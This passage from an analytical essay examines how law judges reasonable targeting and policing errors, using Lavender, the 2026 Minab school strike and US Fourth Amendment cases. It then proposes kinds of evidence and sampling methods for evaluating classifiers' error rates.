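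"Everything feasible" means less than everything possible. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, and other states use nearly the same words. Suppose that keeping a drone over a building for another hour would show whether a family lives there. If the target is a depot, which can't move, the delay does the army almost no harm, so the commander should wait. If a rocket crew inside is about to fire, people may die during the delay, so the commander may attack on weaker evidence. Article 57 doesn't specify how to weigh civilian lives against military disadvantage, so two careful commanders can reach different decisions.

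Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during his retreat. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the tribunal judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a more demanding test in *Galić* (2003). It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The test concerned how many civilians an attack would kill, but lawyers reason similarly about whether a target is military. A commander who acts on a classifier's score without asking how often such scores are wrong has arguably not made reasonable use of the available information.

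### Whether a reasonable error breaks the law

Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who takes every feasible precaution and still destroys a home by mistake has broken international law. One view, which Just Security sets out, is that the target must actually be a military objective, so the strike is a breach on its face even if nobody deserves punishment. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is a military objective is enough.

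The treaty's wording gives the American view some support. It forbids making civilians "the object of attack", which suggests that the attacker's purpose matters. Another argument for the American view is that, under the stricter view, soldiers could break the law when they had no way of knowing how to comply. The main argument for the stricter view is that it gives the victims a claim against the state, which chose to attack and can bear the loss more easily than they can.

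The disagreement matters more for a classifier than for a single strike. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people and the army attacked them all after taking every feasible precaution (the officers' accounts contradict the assumption about precautions), there would be 3,700 breaches on the strict view and perhaps none on the American one.

To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to show intent and knowledge as well as a breach of the law. Just Security therefore considers a negligent targeting error to fall well short of a war crime. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) argues that calling a strike a mistake does not settle whether it was a crime. Several international courts have found criminal intent where the accused was reckless, meaning that they knowingly took an unjustified risk, although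 Hathaway and Khan concede that the case law is inconsistent. One of their examples is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 patients and staff. The US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

Hathaway and Khan also examined the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They found that errors were far more common than the military generally acknowledged and often resulted from the same predictable failures. More prosecutions won't reduce errors that faulty systems cause, so the article's proposals for reform put less weight on punishing individuals and more on each state's duty to correct a system that keeps producing errors. Khan did not contribute to the proposals because she is a working journalist. Hathaway and Khan leave open whether the same duty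 covers AI, but the argument applies easily to a classifier that repeatedly makes the same mistake.

### Errors of fact and errors about the category

The Rome Statute treats mistakes of fact differently from mistakes of law. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks is wrong about a fact, which excuses them if it means they lacked the required intent. If the officer knows it is a school but believes the law allows attacks on any building next to a base, they are wrong about what the category of lawful targets includes, and that generally does not excuse them. Soldiers can't always discover the facts in time, but armies can take legal advice before a war begins.

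A mistake about who belongs in a category can enter a classifier's training labels and recur in every similar case. If an army wrongly treats civil defence workers as militants, as one source said Lavender's developers had, the system may correctly identify each person as a civil defence worker and still mark an unlawful target. The officer approving the strike might have no doubt about the facts.

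It is harder to call a decision a mistake when lawyers dispute the boundary. An army that attacks an armed group's bookkeeper may know the Red Cross's narrower test and reject it. A court could decide that the army was wrong about the law and still consider its view reasonable.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab. They killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The building had once belonged to an adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the base and gained public entrances, a painted sports field and brightly coloured walls. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base,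 and officers at CENTCOM used that entry to set the missiles' coordinates. A naval base is a lawful target, so this was an error of fact, which belongs to the classification stage in Wolf's account of targeting.

A preliminary US military inquiry blamed outdated targeting data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials had also examined whether AI was at fault but thought human error more likely. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a similar account, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In that account, analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

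Later reports put more emphasis on haste and AI. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN in July that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the inquiry's unpublished findings, which Bloomberg reported in September. The inquiry found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody had recorded the change in the main targeting database.

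These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in place for about a decade, and software may then have helped move it into a strike plan before anyone checked it. Just Security warns that a system such as Maven could have made the old label seem better supported by analysis than it was. But if CNN's sources are right, the software displayed warnings that the data were old, and people disregarded them.

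According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human had made the final decision in the strike, whether or not the military had used the company's Claude model. His statement doesn't establish whether that person had the time or information to reject the target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

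The public evidence about the inquiry comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and it seems not to have released the report by early December.

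### Whose conduct a reasonableness test would examine

Verification seems to have been feasible in Minab, because the building could not move, the United States could photograph it, and commercial satellite images showed a school. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare old and new images of a fixed target, six people could check 1,000 targets in about a week (250 hours of work) without alerting the enemy. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Iran's navy a lower priority than missiles, China and North Korea. This helps to explain why the entry was old, but it is a poor reason for using the entry without a check. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the preliminary findings, the group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

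It is less clear whose mistake it was:

| | What they reportedly or presumably had | What a reasonableness test would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Crew who launched the missiles | Coordinates of an approved target | Did anything suggest that the target was wrong? |
| Officers who prepared the target | An old database entry, reportedly with warnings | Why didn't they compare it with current images? |
| Analysts who maintained the records | Images showing that the site had changed | Why didn't the change reach the main database? |
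| Commander and legal adviser | A target file based on the old entry | Did they know of the warnings, or set a pace that ruled out checks? |

The error would probably count as reasonable under a test applied only to the person who launched the missile. The legal adviser may also have acted reasonably, since a review based on the old entry would not have exposed the mistake. Just Security takes this as a sign of a systemic failure. Article 57 refers to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which may not include an analyst who maintained a record years earlier, but a state is responsible for its analysts as well as its commanders.

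In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), a case about a security operation outside any war, the European Court of Human Rights judged the soldiers' actions separately from the planning behind them. British soldiers had shot three members of the IRA in Gibraltar, believing that they were about to set off a bomb by remote control. The three had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, with good reason, and did not find their actions unlawful in themselves. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. On that reasoning, an operator's reasonable trust in a database would not excuse the people who presented its contents as certain.

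According to Just Security, charging individuals over Minab under American military law is more realistic than charging them with war crimes. Dereliction of duty requires proof that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school, but they would have to connect the failure to a particular person.

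Just Security reports that after the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then struck. If the operators could have seen the result of the first strike and redirected or cancelled the remaining missiles, an inquiry would also have to ask why they didn't. If they had programmed all three missiles in advance with no chance to reassess, it would have to ask whether that choice was reasonable.

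### Mistakes by American police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need probable cause to arrest someone or search a car, but only reasonable suspicion, a weaker standard, to stop someone briefly. Three Supreme Court decisions cover an officer's inference, a faulty record and a misread law.

In *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), federal agents stopped a man driving from Missouri towards Oklahoma, where importing liquor was illegal, and searched his car. One agent had arrested him for smuggling liquor a few months earlier and had seen him loading liquor in Missouri. The car also looked heavily laden. The Supreme Court upheld the search, holding that probable cause requires more than bare suspicion but less than the proof needed to convict. Officers may make mistakes, as long as they are those of reasonable people drawing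 sensible conclusions from the facts.

*Herring v. United States* (2009) began when an Alabama investigator arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer listed a warrant for him. Officers found drugs and a pistol. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but had not updated the computer record. The court assumed that the arrest was unconstitutional but voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence. It reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, and that this was an isolated, negligent error some way removed from the arrest. *Herring* therefore limits the remedy for a database error without deciding that the arrest was lawful. The court said that exclusion could still follow from deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, from "recurring or systemic negligence".

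In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), an officer stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out. A state court later decided that the law required only one working light. The Supreme Court upheld the stop eight to one, because the officer's reading of the law was reasonable even though it was wrong. The officer was right about the light, so the error was about the category of unlawful cars. The Court distinguished a stop from criminal liability, which a mistake of law generally can't excuse. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kagan limited the rule to laws that are genuinely ambiguous.

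The reasoning in *Heien* fits an officer at the roadside better than a department that writes a mistaken reading of the law into software. The department has time to ask a lawyer, and its error will recur at every stop the software prompts. It is uncertain whether courts will treat these differences as important, since the test in *Heien* is whether the reading was reasonable, regardless of how often it was used.

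### Why courts don't name a percentage

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be turned into percentages because it depends on all the circumstances. An officer may have a minute to weigh a nervous answer, a tip and a smell of drugs together, usually without data on how often that combination indicates a crime. A fixed percentage could also let police rely on group statistics alone. If the threshold for a stop were 20%, and one car in five on some road carried drugs, police could stop every driver there without noticing anything about any of them.

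*Florida v. Harris* (2013) illustrates the difficulty. The court had to decide whether a drug-sniffing dog's alert gave an officer probable cause. It refused to require records of the dog's performance in the field and said that controlled tests were a better measure, because the reference labels in field records are unreliable. A dog that alerts to an empty car may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier, and when a dog misses drugs, police usually don't search the car, so they never discover the error.

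That is a fair objection to field records, but a controlled test has the base-rate problem described at the start. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alerts are correct. If 2% of the cars it meets on patrol contain drugs, only 28% of its alerts there are correct. The court did allow defendants to challenge a dog's reliability and bring up its field record, so a defense lawyer could make this argument.

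### Stops prompted by driving patterns

Officers must have reasonable suspicion about the particular person they stop, and software that flags unusual journeys makes this requirement harder to uphold. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was collecting data from licence-plate cameras across the country. An algorithm flagged cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then alert local police, who stopped drivers for offences such as speeding or failing to signal.

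Suppose 100 of every 100,000 cars carry drugs, and an algorithm flags half of those and 0.5% of the others. It flags about 550 cars, of which 50 carry drugs, so a flag is right 9% of the time. That is about 90 times the rate for cars picked at random. It is also about the arrest rate at the police roadblocks in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), where officers stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, roughly half for drugs. The Supreme Court held the roadblocks unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control and officers had no individual suspicion of the drivers.

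A prosecutor could reply that the flag is individual, because it depends on the movements of one car. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the court upheld the stop of an airline passenger whose behaviour matched a profile of drug couriers. He had paid $2,100 in cash for his tickets and flown from Hawaii to Miami to stay only 48 hours. But in *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the court found a profile too weak because most of its features described very many innocent travellers. A route flagged by an algorithm could fall under either decision, depending on how many innocent people drive it. To decide which applies, a judge would need the false positive rate and the base rate, and the officer making the stop is unlikely to know them.

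Judges will often not consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the algorithm's flag. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's real motive, so if the driver was speeding, the prosecution can defend the stop without mentioning the algorithm. The flag is more likely to matter if police hold the driver for longer than the traffic offence requires, because under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) they need separate suspicion to do so.

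### One decision and a known error rate

These tests mostly apply to one decision by one person, based on the evidence available at the time. But a classifier's designers can estimate how often it will be wrong before anyone uses it. A commander who approves a strike with 99% confidence may reasonably believe that the target is lawful. Over 1,000 such strikes, each of which looks reasonable on its own, the commander should expect about ten wrong targets and is practically certain to hit at least one.

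Hathaway and Khan quote the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that harm which happens often and predictably can't be called unforeseen. On this view, errors at a known rate are less excusable. The Rome Statute may support this view, because its definition of knowledge includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that this describes ten wrong strikes in 1,000. The defence would answer that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that the commander was 99% sure about that target.

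The broader reply is that every method has an error rate, including human judgment. Commanders of long campaigns know that some strikes will hit the wrong people, even if nobody has calculated how many. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the accountability gap created by weapons that select their own targets is troubling only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. Soldiers who make genuine mistakes of fact usually escape punishment too, and Heller expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

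Bo (2025) disputes this comparison in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems). Because of secrecy, we lack firm statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's error rate. States also haven't agreed on a limit for that rate. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and finds no settled answer. A rate measured on one sample also may not hold in a new battle.

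Bo also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate, because people choose the training data and define what counts as a target, and the system's output then influences what other people decide. At Minab, a person's old label, software and a hurried approval may all have been necessary for the strike. An inquiry that had to classify the strike as either human or machine error would miss much of the explanation. Bo warns against blaming whoever acted last. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

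The missing statistics weaken Heller's claim that machines will be more accurate, but without them no one can show that machines are worse either. Even when errors are entangled, an army could compare officers who use a system with officers who don't, on the same cases, without deciding which component caused each mistake.

If a measured error rate made mistakes less excusable, armies and police forces would have a reason not to measure it. *Herring* already creates some of this incentive. The evidence that the warrant records were reliable included testimony from two clerks who could not remember a similar mix-up. A county that never audits its warrants will seldom have evidence of "systemic negligence" to give a defendant. In war, the duty to verify targets can counter the incentive if courts treat measuring the error rate as a feasible precaution, as Wolf recommends, because an army that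 chose not to measure it could not then use its ignorance as an excuse.

Lawyers have sometimes used a success rate as a defence. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal. It reasoned that if precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures did not necessarily show that they were inadequate. This is sensible, since no precaution can catch everything, but the committee did not say how high the percentage must be. A percentage also doesn't show whether the failures had a common cause. One of NATO's failures was the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which the United States had reportedly relied on an outdated map. Just Security compares it with Minab for that reason.

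Suppose ten of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, and six of the ten relied on records that nobody had checked for years. A week of comparing images would have prevented those six. The other four relied on recent, consistent evidence that happened to be misleading. All ten count equally toward the 1% error rate, but the army has a much better excuse for the four than for the six. Its excuse for the six also weakens with each new campaign that uses unchecked records.

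## What an evaluator would have to show

The law may excuse a mistake made with due care, but it says little about what due care requires of the people who test and approve a classifier. The eight cases suggest what evidence they would need, and also why they would not always need the same amount:

| | Who set the label | What changed between test and field | Who bears a false positive | Can the harm be undone? | Do errors come to light? |
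|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Army intelligence staff | Threshold, civilians' behaviour, perhaps the definition | The person marked, family and neighbours | No | Rarely |
| Maven in Somalia and Syria | The attacking force, sometimes outside monitors | Terrain and the rules for strikes | People struck and their families | No | Sometimes, years later |
| Plainfield crime predictions | Victims and police who recorded crimes | Little, since the test used live predictions | Residents, if police patrol more | Partly | Only if someone compares the records |
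| British benefit checks | Officials, often relying on a claimant's silence | Procedure and length of travel records | Eligible claimants | Money yes, hardship no | Often, if the claimant replies |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City staff | Perhaps the mix of applicants | Applicants under investigation | Partly | False positives usually, misses rarely |
| Hate speech detection | Paid labellers or moderators | Share of hateful and offensive posts | People whose posts disappear | Mostly | If the user appeals |
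| Chatbot filters | Company policy or another model | Requests and users' purposes | Legitimate users | Usually | Blocks usually, misses rarely |
| Sepsis alerts | A clinical rule applied to records | Patient mix and doctors' suspicion | Patients and busy staff | Mostly | Usually, after discharge |

A single standard would not fit all eight, mainly because only some errors can be corrected. If HMRC wrongly stops a family's child benefit, the family can object and HMRC can repay the money. An evaluator could let such a scheme start small so that its operators can learn from mistakes. Someone killed because of a wrong flag can't appeal, and the witnesses may never meet an investigator. Brian Castner, a crisis adviser at Amnesty International, told The Intercept that none of the 150 people his organisation had interviewed about attacks in Somalia had discussed them with a Somali or American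 official. So for air strikes, most of the evidence has to exist before the classifier is first used.

Armies may also try new systems where few people are watching. Shabibi reports that Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

The cases also differ in who benefits from a correct flag. A sepsis alert may lead to needless antibiotics for one patient and save another, so hospital staff weigh both errors on behalf of the same group. Welfare applicants don't benefit from being flagged for fraud, nor do suspected militants from being put on a target list. When one group benefits and another suffers the errors, someone representing the second group should have a say in the threshold.

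### Seven kinds of evidence

The following list is a proposal based on what went wrong, or what evaluators left out, in the eight cases. No court or legislature has adopted it. An operator who can't supply every item can't yet justify calling the classifier's errors reasonable.

1. A written definition of the category, with results under its main rivals. It is unclear which definition Lavender's checkers used. The researchers who scored one sepsis model against three definitions showed that the comparison is practical.
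2. Precision on a random sample of flags from the field, judged by people who don't answer to the operator. HMRC tested one procedure and rolled out another. The judges should not know which cases the classifier flagged, so the sample should also include some unflagged ones.
3. An estimate of misses. The reported Lavender check contained no information about them, and a social media company can raise its precision simply by removing fewer posts.
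4. Results by group. Northern Ireland supplied about 3% of HMRC's matches, so a random sample of 300 would contain only about nine families from there. The evaluator has to sample each group that might fare badly, and has to think of the right groups. Amsterdam did not test how its model treated parents.
5. A human baseline on the same cases. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and Manchester police officers predicted repeat violence poorly. Lavender's reported 10% error rate has no such comparison.
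6. A threshold justified by the costs of error. Hospitals can do this with net benefit. The Israeli army reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when it ran short of targets, which has nothing to do with how harmful the errors were.
7. Limits, fixed in advance, at which use stops. HMRC sharply increased its enquiries before it knew how the earlier ones had turned out.

With this evidence, an error is reasonable if the evaluation had led people to expect errors of that kind at about that rate, if someone accountable had accepted the rate for stated reasons, and if the classifier was still within its limits. This test applies to the system and doesn't excuse an officer who ignores clear evidence that a particular flag is wrong.

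### Estimating misses when members are rare

The third item is the hardest. Suppose a classifier leaves a million people unflagged, and an evaluator checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no members of the category. If one in 1,000 were a member, the sample would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the 95% confidence level, the evaluator can't rule out that about 0.1% of the unflagged people, or 1,000 of the million, are members. For any large random sample with no members, the 95% upper limit on the share of members is roughly three divided by the sample size.

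Whether as many as 1,000 misses would matter depends on how many members the classifier found. If it correctly flagged 50,000 people, its sensitivity is at least 98%, but if it correctly flagged only 500, it could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Lowering the upper limit on misses to 100 people would take about 30,000 checks.

Using the classifier's scores to choose whom to check can make the checks more productive, because misses tend to cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 people with scores just below it include 400 members, and the other 980,000 include 98. The table compares three ways to spend 3,000 checks. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true total of 498.

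| | Checks near the threshold | Checks elsewhere | Misses found on average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 60 | About 2,940 | 1.5 | 410 |
| Extra checks near the threshold | 600 | 2,400 | 12 | 230 |
| Nearly all near the threshold | 2,900 | 100 | 58 | 980 |

The evaluator then has to weight the results back to the population. In the second row, each person checked near the threshold represents about 33 people, and each person checked elsewhere represents about 408, so 12 misses near the threshold correspond to about 400 in that band. Without the weights, the evaluator would scale 12 misses in 3,000 checks up to 4,000 in the million, eight times too many. A simple random sample would need more than 9,000 checks to be as precise as the second design.

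The third design finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. It usually finds none among the 100 people checked elsewhere, so it puts the total at about 400, which looks precise. About once in 100 attempts it finds one, and because that person represents 9,800 people, the estimate jumps to more than 10,000.

Even the second design can miss many members. If 2,400 checks elsewhere find no members, that part of the population could still contain about 1,200. The risk is greatest when a classifier gives low scores to a whole type of member, such as hateful posts against a group missing from its training data.

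Labelling errors can easily outnumber real misses in such a sample, so a second person should reread every apparent miss. If the two readers agree on the facts but disagree on the label, the evaluator should report the estimate under both definitions of the category.

An evaluator could more easily estimate sensitivity from members of the category who were found independently of the classifier. If tip-offs exposed 200 wrong benefit claims and the classifier had already flagged 120 of them, its sensitivity for such claims is about 60%. As with testing Lavender on known militants, the result may not hold for members who are harder to notice.

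### Choosing between two classifiers

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which of two classifiers is better, or whether a classifier is better than the staff it would replace. It is tempting to label only the cases on which the two disagree. This works for accuracy, because on every other case both are right or both are wrong. It can fail for F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1:

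F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all members + all flags)

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten cases, four of them members. The classifiers, here called A and B, disagree on three cases. A flags all three, B flags none, and only one of the three is a member. Both flag another three cases, and neither flags the remaining four. The other three members must be somewhere among those seven cases, and the winner depends on where:

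| Location of the other three members | A's F1 | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four cases that neither flagged | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the three cases that both flagged | 0.80 | 0.86 |

In the first row, A finds one member and B finds none, so A does better despite its false flags. In the second row, A finds four members and B finds three, but A raises twice as many flags. B is more accurate in both rows because it is right on two of the three disputed cases.

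To see how often this matters, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined 3,200 pairs of classifiers on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, in batches of 500 cases. In the 28 test settings they had kept out of their pilot, the labels on disputed cases were not enough to determine the better classifier for about 21% of pairs, because either one could still have been ahead by at least 0.01. Knowing exactly how many members the batch contained reduced this to about 11%. An evaluator who guessed the winner in these undecided pairs would often have been right.

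The proposed remedy is to keep labelling cases on which the classifiers agree until the choice cannot be wrong by more than a set tolerance, whatever the remaining labels and the number of category members turn out to be. With a tolerance of 0.01 and the best of three labelling orders, this took about 75 labels per batch on average. The guarantee covers only that batch and assumes that the labels are correct, so for a contested category the evaluator would have to repeat the comparison under each definition. F1 also counts a miss and a false flag as equally bad. If one does far more harm than the other, net benefit is a better basis for the choice.

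### Checking again during use

Even good evidence goes out of date, and some faults appear only in use. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines autonomous drones that mistake civilians for targets when they detect a pattern on local traditional clothing from a certain angle. The testers had included such clothing but had not tested it from that angle. Several platoons each see a mistaken killing, attribute it to bad luck and keep using the drones for a month.

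Many rules call for a new legal review when someone modifies a weapon or uses it in a new setting. Neither has happened here, because the drones had the fault from the start and people have only now learned of it. Kwik therefore wants reviews to remain provisional after a system enters service. Reviewers would collect field data without waiting for complaints, while units would track civilian harm and share reports with each other and their superiors.

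Commanders would also have to respond before they understood the fault. If they know only that the victims were local civilians, they should assume that the drones are unreliable around all local civilians. It would be unreasonable to guess that the victims' clothing was the cause and keep flying the drones wherever nobody is wearing it. Commanders should also suspend a targeting assistant that makes repeated errors nobody can explain. Kwik accepts that the first accident may be excusable but considers it unreasonable to carry on after such warnings.

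Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, puts more of the duty on the state. Someone planning an attack can't fix poor training or faulty intelligence files, but a government can. Margulies proposes that governments set benchmarks for civilian harm, often at a level their forces have already achieved. A government that changed its targeting policy would publish the expected effect on civilians, give its reasons and answer comments from outside groups.

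One possible benchmark is the US military's practice in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2012, when it regularly assessed civilian harm and adapted its operations to reduce the risk. Margulies criticises President Obama's 2013 rules for drone strikes outside active war zones for not explaining why those assessments had stopped.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) proposes firmer requirements. A targeting algorithm would fail its test if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem, such as the red cross, was present. Before deployment, a senior commander would have to certify that the system had been validated for local aid workers and civilian conditions. Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms were involved in incidents that harmed civilians.

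The proposals have different weaknesses. A test before deployment can't find a fault that nobody thought to test for. Kwik's approach could find such a fault, but it leaves the decision to stop with commanders who may be under pressure to continue. Kwik also concedes that tracking harm after every attack takes people and equipment from other tasks. A benchmark based on past performance depends on honest counting, so a force that stops looking for civilian deaths will appear to meet the benchmark. Margulies admits that benchmarks would also be hard to enforce.

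None of the three sets an error rate at which use must stop. Setting one would reduce the pressure on whoever has to decide whether to stop, and checking it doesn't need much data. In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the families it sent enquiries to were eligible. Suppose HMRC had picked 100 of the rollout's first enquiries at random, waited for the results, and promised to halt if more than 50 of the families proved eligible. If the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot, the chance of halting would have been about 1%. At the rollout's actual rate of 61%, it would have been about 98%. HMRC would have had to wait until nearly all 100 enquiries had closed, because eligible families tend to reply first.

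### Objections

Some lawyers fear that numbers will replace the judgment that the law requires in war. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and there is no formula for "excessive". Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that software which estimates casualties and recommends strikes encourages commanders to treat the rule as a calculation.

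Dorsey sees a precedent in the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" used by the United States and some of its allies. If a strike is expected to kill fewer civilians than this number, it may go ahead without higher-level approval. Such a number can influence a commander's judgment even after new information has made it irrelevant. Commanders who routinely follow a system's recommendations may also lose the ability to judge without them.

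With the seven items, an evaluator can show how often a flagged person really is a militant, but not how many bystanders' deaths would be excessive, which is a question of proportionality. An evaluator still has to measure the error rate, because a commander can't learn it by thinking hard about one case.

Dorsey's warning still applies to how people would use the result. Once an army has set a limit of 10% wrong flags, its officers may treat any flag as good enough while the rate stays below 10%, as reportedly happened after Lavender's sample check. The limit should therefore be used only to halt use of the system, never to justify a particular strike. To prevent the loss of skill, armies would also need to have officers practise deciding without the system.

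Labels can be independent without being published, which answers a second objection, that secrecy rules them out. Inspectors with security clearance who report to a parliament or another ministry could judge a sample of files, much as the National Audit Office examined HMRC's scheme. An army's own inquiries are a weaker substitute. According to Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon investigation of the 2018 strike near El Buur, in which a woman and a child died, found that the forces had followed standard procedures. Given those deaths, an evaluator would examine the procedures themselves.

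Outsiders can also gather some labels without access to secret files, as Airwars did in Yemen. Witnesses can often say who the victims were, though not why the military chose the target. If a government refuses access even to cleared inspectors, its secrecy may be justified, but the public then has no good reason to accept its claim that the errors were reasonable.

Waiting for evidence can also lead to deaths. Margulies lists poor access to technology, including AI and high-resolution video, among the causes of avoidable civilian deaths, so a delay could harm civilians as well as soldiers. He also points out that a soldier facing an enemy army can't hold an inquiry before firing. That is a good reason to allow quick decisions in battle, but approving a system for thousands of decisions is less urgent. At an hour per file, ten analysts could judge 300 flagged names in about four days. Hospitals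 can collect evidence while an alert runs silently, and an agency can begin with uses in which a wrong flag does little harm.

Gathering the remaining evidence may take months, and if a classifier saves lives, people may die in the meantime. An operator who uses this argument to deploy early should be able to show that the classifier does save lives, which remains uncertain for sepsis alerts. It may sometimes be right to deploy a classifier before estimating how many cases it misses, if people would otherwise have no warning system. Postponing an estimate of its precision is harder to justify when a false positive can kill.

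Finally, some people object to certain uses whatever the error rate, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did to the welfare experiment. The seven items can help an evaluator decide whether an error was reasonable in an otherwise legitimate use, but not whether the use is legitimate.

Testing also can't guarantee that a classifier will never make a given error. An algorithm that correctly recommended no target in 3,000 test scenes with a red cross could still fail in one such scene in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for misses. If even one such failure would be unacceptable, the only safe course is to keep the algorithm from recommending targets where aid workers might be present.
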